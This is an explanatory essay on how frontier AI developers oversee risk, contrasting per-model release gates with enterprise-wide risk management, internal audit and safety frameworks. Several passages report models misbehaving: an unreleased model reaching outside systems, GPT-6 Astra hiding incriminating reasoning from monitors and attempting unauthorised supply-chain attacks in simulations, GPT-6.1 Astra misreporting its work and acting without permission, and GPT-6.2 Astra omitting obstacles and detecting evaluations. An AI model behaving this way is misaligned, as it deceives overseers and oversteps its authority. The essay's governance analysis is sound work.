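# Enterprise-wide and product-level risk oversight at frontier AI developers

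## How companies oversee risky products, and what frontier AI developers do

Companies whose products can do serious harm limit that harm in two main ways. Product-level oversight assesses each product separately, usually with a test it must pass before release. In enterprise-wide oversight, the board of directors and central functions such as risk management and internal audit oversee all of the company's activities together. Drug makers, banks and aircraft builders use both. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began with product-level oversight, and people now disagree about whether it is enough. Most of the terms used in this debate come from ordinary corporate governance.

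### The board and the managers

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and answers for the company's conduct. The chief executive and the managers below run the business. Responsibility for risk is divided in the same way. In *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a guide from an American law firm, Lipton, Cain and colleagues say that directors cannot and should not manage risk from day to day. Instead, directors must satisfy themselves that managers have built a system for doing so, that it suits the company's strategy, and that it works as intended. This is difficult because only one or two directors on a typical American board work at the company, so the others depend heavily on what managers choose to tell them.

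Boards divide their work among committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts, and New York Stock Exchange rules also require it to discuss the company's policies for assessing and managing risk. Some boards add a separate risk committee. US law requires large bank holding companies to have one, with at least one experienced risk manager on it, but risk committees are uncommon elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues cite a survey in which only 12% of S&P 500 companies had a standing risk committee in 2024.

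Within management, a chief risk officer (where a company has one) compiles an overview of risks from every part of the business and challenges the people who run the business. A product safety team has the narrower job of knowing one product well, testing it, and advising managers on whether it is fit to sell.

### The risk management cycle

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the organised process by which a whole company identifies, measures, limits and reports its risks. The usual guidance comes from two voluntary documents. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) sets out twenty principles and was published by COSO, a committee sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, is a short set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for any kind of organisation or risk. ISO does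 not allow companies to use its standard for certification, so a company can adopt the vocabulary without any outsider checking its practice.

The cycle begins when the company decides how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims. COSO calls this amount risk appetite. Risk tolerance is a more precise limit on the risk a company will accept, ideally expressed as the probability of a specified harm per year. For example, a drug maker might accept no more than a 1% chance per year of a contaminated batch reaching patients.

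Managers then identify what could go wrong and estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be. ISO uses the word "likelihood" rather than "probability" so that estimates can be expressed in words as well as numbers. Next, the managers compare each risk with the limit and rank the risks by severity. The drug maker can then treat a risk by adding an inspection, changing a supplier, buying insurance or no longer making the drug. ISO calls any measure that maintains or changes a risk a "control", and notes that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume. Finally, the managers report the results to senior managers and the board, and repeat the process as conditions change.

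A product team could take all the steps described so far for its own product. What COSO calls the portfolio view needs the whole company, because managers add the risks together and look at the total. COSO recommends this because a risk can start in one part of a company and do its damage in another. Suppose the drug maker sells three medicines, each with its own safety team, and one plant makes an ingredient for all three. Each medicine passes its own team's tests, but no team is responsible for asking what happens to the company or its patients if that plant fails.

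Companies often miss such links. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a board briefing from the Institute of Internal Auditors, warns that company-wide risks become harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, only 9% of whom reported a mature effort to integrate the work of these functions.

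### Three lines in a drug company

The Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains, describes who in a company carries out the activities that make up enterprise risk management (ERM). In the IIA's version, the lines are roles that operate at the same time.

In the drug company, the scientists who design a medicine and the managers who run the plant are the first line. They own the risk because their decisions create it. Quality and drug-safety staff are the second line. They set standards, monitor reports of side effects, and challenge the plant manager who wants to ship a doubtful batch. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors might review the files on fifty batches that failed inspection to check whether the quality staff held them back, but they make no decisions about batches themselves. They report their findings to the board as well as to management.

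Second-line staff are part of management, and the IIA accepts that they are never fully independent of it, whatever the organisation chart shows. A company can make them more independent by giving its chief risk officer a direct line to the board, which some regulators require. Internal audit is more independent still, because the board hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head without managers present.

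It is less clear which line the product safety team belongs to, since the IIA lets one team hold both first-line and second-line roles. A team that answers to the head of the product will find it harder to delay a launch than one that answers to the chief risk officer. In July 2026, the IIA replaced its older paper on the Three Lines Model with a new statement (IIA, 2026). Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

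### Tail risk and concentrated exposure

These oversight processes work best on losses that happen often enough for companies to count them. They work less well on tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss.

Suppose a company has ten products. Nine of them each have a 10% chance per year of losing $10 million, and the tenth has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing $50 billion. In nearly every year the tenth product looks like the safest, and it has about a 98% chance of going twenty years without a loss. Yet its average loss is $50 million a year, against $9 million for the other nine together. If the company is worth $20 billion, even that average is misleading, because the company would not survive a $50 billion loss and so could not make up for it in later years. If the loss falls mainly on people outside the company, its accounts will also understate the harm.

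The same company has concentrated exposure, meaning that one product line or unit accounts for most of a company's possible loss. Its tenth product accounts for more than 99%. Lipton and colleagues advise boards to review "risk concentrations and risk interrelationships" with management, along with the likelihood and impact of each category of risk.

Exposure can also be concentrated in a part that several products share, which a list of products doesn't show. Suppose each of ten products has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If the failures all come from a fault in a part that the ten products share, the chance is 1%.

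### From training to release

AI products normally share an underlying model. A frontier developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further, partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning), until it follows instructions and does useful work. Staff test it along the way. Often the developer's own employees then use the model, for example to write code or to run experiments that feed into the next model. This is called internal deployment. The developer may release the model to customers weeks or months later, or not at all.

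An AI model goes into many products at once when it is released. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through its own chat application and through a programming interface that other companies can build on, so a bank's help desk and a programmer's coding assistant may run on the same model. If someone finds a way to trick that model into giving advice on weapons, every product built on it has the flaw unless the product adds its own safeguards. "Product-level" oversight at an AI developer therefore normally means oversight of each model.

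The term "product" does not fit frontier AI exactly, because a release can be a model or an agent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists both the model GPT-4o and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, among the releases for which the company had published safety findings.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents.

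Most frameworks are based on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Staff test whether a model is near the threshold. If it is, the developer has committed to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), restrict what users can get from the model, or withhold it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Nine also included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

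OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds for a model's capabilities. A model that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, High means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Critical includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

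In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. An unreleased model had also reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

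The frameworks cover fairly similar catastrophic risks. In METR's table, eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks if Cohere's entry on malware is counted. Six cover the automation of AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Only three name misalignment or loss of control, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend or that people can no longer direct it.

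Anthropic has changed its framework since that count, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The policy places the near-term danger mostly inside AI companies, where a widely used model might sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

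A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It is the clearest example of product-level oversight because it covers one model as of one date. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. Each must cover all of its publicly released models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered.

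### Four views

Views on how frontier AI developers should oversee risk fall into four groups. Some people would judge each model as a product and rely on tests and safeguards strong enough to stop a release. Advocates of enterprise-wide risk management want the board and central risk functions to oversee everything the developer does, including work that never becomes a product. A group of legal scholars want the law to regulate the developer as a company, with its models as one part of what regulators examine. Others doubt that even a well-organised company can oversee a catastrophic risk alone, and call for outside checks.

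The camps disagree about whether the danger lies in single models or in everything a developer does. They also disagree about whether company-wide oversight still works when one unit accounts for nearly all of the possible loss, and about how much the law can require of directors when a single product could ruin their company. Two practical doubts affect all of these disagreements: whether a board can recognize the danger in time and stop it, and whether anyone can measure and limit the chance of a catastrophe across a whole company.

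## The case for judging each model as a product

Supporters of product-level oversight first argue that a test result has to be about something definite, such as a finished model. A second team can load the same weights, run the same prompts and see whether it gets the same answers, but it can't repeat an assessment of a company's overall risk in that way.

Reviewing each model as a product also leads to a clear decision, because the company either releases the model or doesn't, and somebody has to approve the release. By contrast, a board that receives a quarterly report on forty risks can discuss it and ask for more detail without deciding anything.

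Product-level oversight also gives the work to the people who know the model best. The engineers who trained it know which abilities improved unexpectedly and which tests resemble its training data, and a central risk officer would have to ask them. Each model's test records also help investigators if something goes wrong later. If a model helps a criminal write malware, for example, they can look up the tests on that version and find out whether the testers missed the ability, a safeguard failed, or a manager approved the release despite the results.

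Governments already regulate medicines and aircraft this way, and both systems show what a product test needs in order to work.

### Drug approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the American system for regulating medicines as "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to test its product before taking the next step, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The testing and the veto reinforce each other, because companies follow the regulator's testing rules when they can't sell a product without the results.

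A drug company first develops a molecule and tests it on animals. Before testing it on people, the company needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept it as an investigational new drug. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease. Phase II and III trials measure safety and benefit in patients, and the FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether to let the company sell the drug. After approval, the FDA can still require more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

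The FDA's veto affects companies long before the agency uses it. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the FDA usually wants more evidence than a company would collect for its own purposes, so companies test more. New drugs also earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so a drug company nearly always has another application coming and a reason to keep the agency's trust.

### Aircraft type certification

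The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design, known as its type, before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft. After the manufacturer applies, the FAA decides which airworthiness rules the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test, ground test or flight test.

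The manufacturer carries out this programme. FAA engineers check the findings or delegate some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. This delegation drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. If the design meets every rule, the FAA issues a type certificate. The factory needs a separate production certificate, and each aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The manufacturer must get approval for any major change to the design. When a defect appears in service, the FAA can order airlines to fix it or stop flying the aircraft.

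Aviation also has a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. Under FAA guidance, a system failure that would destroy a large airliner must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators reached that figure by dividing an overall limit of one in ten million among roughly a hundred possible failures. If a fleet flies ten million hours a year, each such failure should happen at most about once a century.

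No test flight could confirm a number that small, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they know from testing and long service. Product-level oversight can therefore deal with tail risk when people understand how the product fails. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a large AI model. In its 2026 guidance on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi quotes the passage in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

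### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told the US Congress in 2023 that he favoured an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell list other licensing proposals, including some from Microsoft and from the Future of Life Institute jointly with Encode Justice. The proposals they review differ on whether releasing a model, developing one, or running a large data centre would require a licence.

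Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug system would transfer easily. It works, they argue, because several conditions hold at once:

- The law identifies the thing to regulate, which is the molecule.
- Regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are established ways to measure the damage.
- Side effects tend to be common enough in trials for statistics to work.
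- Companies find it hard to hide either the development of a drug or the tests on it.

Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define, and many parties build and adapt it. Harm can spread beyond the user, and nobody can assign a probability to some harms. An FDA approval covers a drug for particular medical conditions, whereas people use one general-purpose model for tax returns, chemistry homework and computer security.

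These objections to copying the FDA are serious, but they don't refute the basic idea of testing a model before releasing it. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect better evaluation methods and regulatory experiments to ease some of the difficulties. Meanwhile, AI developers have set up their own gates, which are reviews that a model must pass before it goes any further. Each company reviews its own models and decides whether they pass.

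### OpenAI's process, from test to release

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appears to be Version 2, dated April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, commits the company to keep using the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds.

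The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons and several forms of autonomous behaviour are on a second list for further research. OpenAI deals with political persuasion under other policies.

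Each tracked area has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a High model removes an existing bottleneck to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. In self-improvement, a High model has the same effect, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be improvements the size of a new model generation taking a fifth as long as they did in 2024, sustained for several months.

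The process then runs as follows.

1. **Coverage.** Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through the process. So does any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. A major change in how customers can use an old model can also trigger a review. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.
2. **Capability tests.** Staff run automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because an attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI treats the score as a minimum, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model.
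3. **Capabilities Report.** The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive" first, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts.
4. **Safeguards Report.** If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, and give evidence of how well those work. They also estimate the remaining risk. Safeguards against a malicious user include refusals, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Safeguards against a misaligned model include training it to follow instructions, supervising its actions, and restricting the systems it can reach.
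5. **Recommendation.** The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
6. **Decision.** The chief executive, or a person he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

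The Safety Advisory Group has less power than this list may suggest. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't delay a decision by withholding its advice. The person responsible for the company's revenue also makes the final decision within management, whereas an FDA reviewer can refuse to approve a company's drug.

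OpenAI has since added checks before the final release review. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Supporters of product-level oversight can cite the first review to answer the complaint that a release test comes too late to prevent harm inside the company.

### A model that reached Critical and passed

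GPT-6 Astra, the subject of OpenAI's August 2026 warning about cyberattacks, was the company's first model to go through this process at the Critical level. Under Version 2 of the framework, development should halt until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

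OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but let others continue under tighter security. By its own account, it concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. In mid-August it was still rewriting the framework, so it was working out what would be enough for a Critical model while it had a model that might be Critical waiting for release. It released Astra on September 3, having found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

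When OpenAI released Astra, it limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and monitored all external use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra was better at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on.

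The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reached a less reassuring result. In simulations, it found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people go on to install, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two findings don't contradict each other, since they come from different tests. Judging models one at a time has an advantage here, because both findings concern the same named model and a reader can compare them and ask why they differ.

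### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar design. Version 3.0, as METR described it in December 2025, uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company traces the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities it would need to cause that harm. One level, for example, covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons to add severe expected harm.

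Google DeepMind has levels for harmful manipulation and misalignment. OpenAI leaves harmful manipulation to other policies, and its framework considers misalignment mainly when staff assess whether the safeguards on an already capable model are good enough. A model that deceives its users could therefore raise concern at both companies, but at different points in the review. Deception soon became a reason for OpenAI to cancel a release.

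### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. But it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Mint describes this as a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. OpenAI gave up this version but hoped to train later GPT-6 models from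 the same base.

Jain explained the reasons for the decision, but the public accounts do not identify who made it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the same division of authority. It is also unclear what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether anyone in senior management disagreed.

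Even so, the case is good evidence that a review of a single model can stop a major release. OpenAI cancelled despite having a planned date and a strong competitor, and thezvi judged that the cancellation left Anthropic, with its Opus 5.5 model, in a strong position. Engineers could also act on the specific reasons given, whereas they could not have worked out what to fix from a general finding that the company was taking too much risk.

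The decision is weaker evidence about catastrophe. Altman called it part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. He had a point, because customers notice when an assistant misreports its work or does things they didn't ask for, so safety and sales both favored the decision. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical cyber capabilities, was closer to that case, and OpenAI released it with added safeguards.

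### Pressure to pass

Critics of release gates worry most that the people deciding will feel pressure to approve the model. By the time they decide, the company has paid for the training, customers are expecting the product, and a rival may be about to launch.

AI developers are clearly under commercial pressure. OpenAI's August 2026 pause came days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Later that year, California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This is one side's claim, but developers' written rules do leave room for pressure to influence safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’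 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion at key decision points, that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions, and that some commitments have weakened over time without clear justification.

The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

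Supporters of gates can fairly reply that a company will face pressure wherever it makes the decision. A board or a central risk committee would face the same investors and the same rival. A company that gives in at a gate at least leaves a record, with a threshold set before the test, a report to compare with it, and a dated decision about one model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1, though it may have been milder. Because OpenAI published findings on a particular model, outsiders can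 ask why it passed and GPT-6.1 didn't.

The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A drug has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but a model that detects a test may behave differently. If it behaves better during tests, a clean result is weaker evidence of what it will do for customers, even if the testers are honest.

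Companies can also make it easier for someone to say no to a release. According to thezvi, OpenAI's 2026 guidance on training runs calls for written dissents and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers. A similar rule for releases would be a modest change.

Drug approval goes further, because the FDA's reviewers don't work for the company that wants to sell the drug. OpenAI has taken a step towards outside review by giving four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, "deep access" to its models and internal systems. ITPro describes rights to inspect and to publish findings, but doesn't mention a right to stop a release. The *Preparedness Framework* keeps that power inside OpenAI.

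## The case for enterprise-wide risk management

A release review relies on work done elsewhere in the company. Someone decides which dangers to test for, a security team must protect the model's weights before and after the review, and managers choose what to tell the board about the results. Advocates of enterprise-wide risk management want a named person to be responsible for each of these jobs and someone independent to check that the work gets done. They add that developers needn't invent a system for this, because most listed companies already use one.

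Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the first detailed proposal for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He started from the practical problem that it is often unclear whether an AI company's researchers, lawyers or governance team is responsible for managing risk.

### Three lines at an AI developer

In Schuett's scheme, the first line consists of the people who build the models. At a research lab, the senior researcher in charge of a project is also responsible for its risks, while at a large technology company the manager of each AI product is. Responsibility then passes up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting it between several executives, because that dilutes it. First-line staff run the risk management cycle for their own models, and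 might reduce a risk by offering a model only through an interface the company controls.

The second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance staff. In 2022, research labs usually had no such team, and those at large technology companies mostly dealt with lawsuits and reputation. Schuett would widen the existing team's duties rather than set up a separate AI risk team, because a separate team could make it less clear who is responsible.

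He would also avoid giving second-line duties to the technical safety, ethics and policy teams, since they rarely see risk management as their job. That choice is debatable, because a risk officer without safety researchers on the team would struggle to argue with a research lead about whether a test measures deception. Critics of the three lines model in banking have long complained that the second line lacks the expertise to challenge the first.

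Internal audit is the third line. Auditors could hire a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for dangers that the first two lines missed. The auditors could also look for ways around the company's policies. Large technology companies already had internal auditors, who would need to learn about AI, while the labs knew about AI but had no auditors.

Suppose a new model fails the company's cyberattack tests, and a research lead reports that it can't carry out a serious attack. The risk team asks whether the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have. Months later, an auditor reviews the files on the last ten models to find out how often the risk team asked that question and whether anyone reran a test because of it.

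Schuett thinks one of the best arguments for the scheme is that auditors would find practices that look good on paper but don't work. They would also find gaps, such as a risk that two teams each assume the other is handling.

### An independent source for the board

Schuett made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), arguing that it would make the board less dependent on what executives choose to tell it. A chief risk officer can report how large the risks are, while the head of audit can tell the board how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

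An AI developer's testing method could be flawed even if the model behaves the same in tests as it does with customers. The company may never have tested for a particular ability. During training, the people who run the tests are often the people who built the model. Most tests also record what a model does without showing why, so they could miss a model that hides an ability. Schuett proposes that auditors ask how the company chose its tests, find out what other developers test for, and challenge convenient interpretations of the results.

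Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework by sitting in on meetings and reading the documents. They are under less pressure to approve a model than the staff who apply the framework.

Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's. In 2023, directors who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld important information dismissed him as chief executive, and then had to resign from the board. Internal audit would at least have given them someone to ask who didn't work for Altman. Schuett doesn't claim that it would have changed the outcome, and too little is public to say.

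He also suggests that employees could take safety concerns to the auditors. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire her for objecting to a release could then tell someone independent of that manager without revealing secrets to an outsider.

All this would take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett expects that auditors would have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have added weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over auditors who nominally don't answer to them, so Schuett wants external auditors as well.

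### What the auditors would examine

Schuett did not specify what an audit team would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question and divides the work into three levels.

At the model level, auditors check whether the company's tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether its filters still block harmful answers when someone tries to get past them. These checks give the most direct evidence of danger, but their results go out of date fastest because people keep finding new tricks. They also require scarce specialists and can delay a release. Even perfect results don't rule out every danger, since no safeguard inside a model prevents a thief from copying its weights.

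A system-level audit examines the company around the model, including who can access an unreleased model, whether the logs capture misuse, whether anyone acts on an alarm, and whether the response team could contain an incident. Ordinary computer security auditing already has methods for much of this, and the findings stay valid for longer than findings about the model itself. But a system-level audit doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, so it can't establish how strong the controls need to be.

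Governance-level audits examine who can approve or override a release, whether warnings reach the board, and whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Auditors can do most of this through interviews and documents, so this level is the cheapest and least disruptive. It is also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but left known flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited. A developer that wanted to look well governed at little expense could stop at this level, which is a good reason to plan all three levels together.

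The head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, plans roughly the next year's audits around the company's largest risks, rather than auditing each department in turn, and reports the findings to the board. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are likewise expected to decide who will give the board this kind of assurance.

Annual audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. They would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable systems, and audit models and fast-changing controls more often when an incident or an unexpected jump in ability justifies it. After a sudden problem, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software could also check logs and access controls continuously,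 but it would need to be audited too.

### Secrecy and scarce expertise

A developer can staff its audit team with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two.

Employees learn how the company works in practice and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company. Outsiders may not trust them, though, because the company is in effect assessing itself. The people with the right skills may also come from the safety team, where they helped design the controls they would audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period to address this.

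An outside audit firm can start quickly and looks more independent. Its staff know how to run an audit but probably know less about frontier models than the people they are auditing. The firm may also hope to sell the same company consulting or software, and it needs to take confidential information outside the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can change the mix of internal and external auditors as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and was doing most of it with its own staff by 2024.

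Professional standards give internal auditors access to everything they need. At an AI developer, that could include the model's weights, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share. Written procedures are more sensitive because an attacker could use them to learn how the safeguards work. Incident records and staff interviews can expose weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed, and logs and weights are the most sensitive.

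Unfortunately, the riskiest material is also some of the most informative. An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can tell whether a control exists and seems well designed, but not whether anyone uses it. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX programme, for example, found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Developers can narrow the problem by giving outside reviewers limited access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, access to the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, but limited how long the access lasted and how much Apollo could request. Anthropic let METR review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly through written answers, interviews and a checklist, and METR identified where the evidence was strong or limited. Gomez and colleagues say that if a developer can't safely allow even this much access, auditors should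 offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't see.

Secrecy therefore strengthens the argument for internal audit in particular. A developer can reasonably refuse to show its weights to an accounting firm, but it has much less reason to refuse an employee who already works inside its security perimeter.

### What developers have put in writing

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, have measured how much of this work developers promise to do. In the March 2026 version of their assessment, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025) score twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

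The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges and who checks. Each company receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on most criteria. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means nothing is missing. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team then took weighted averages.

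The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% |
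| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Every peer's best practice combined | 51% | 75% |

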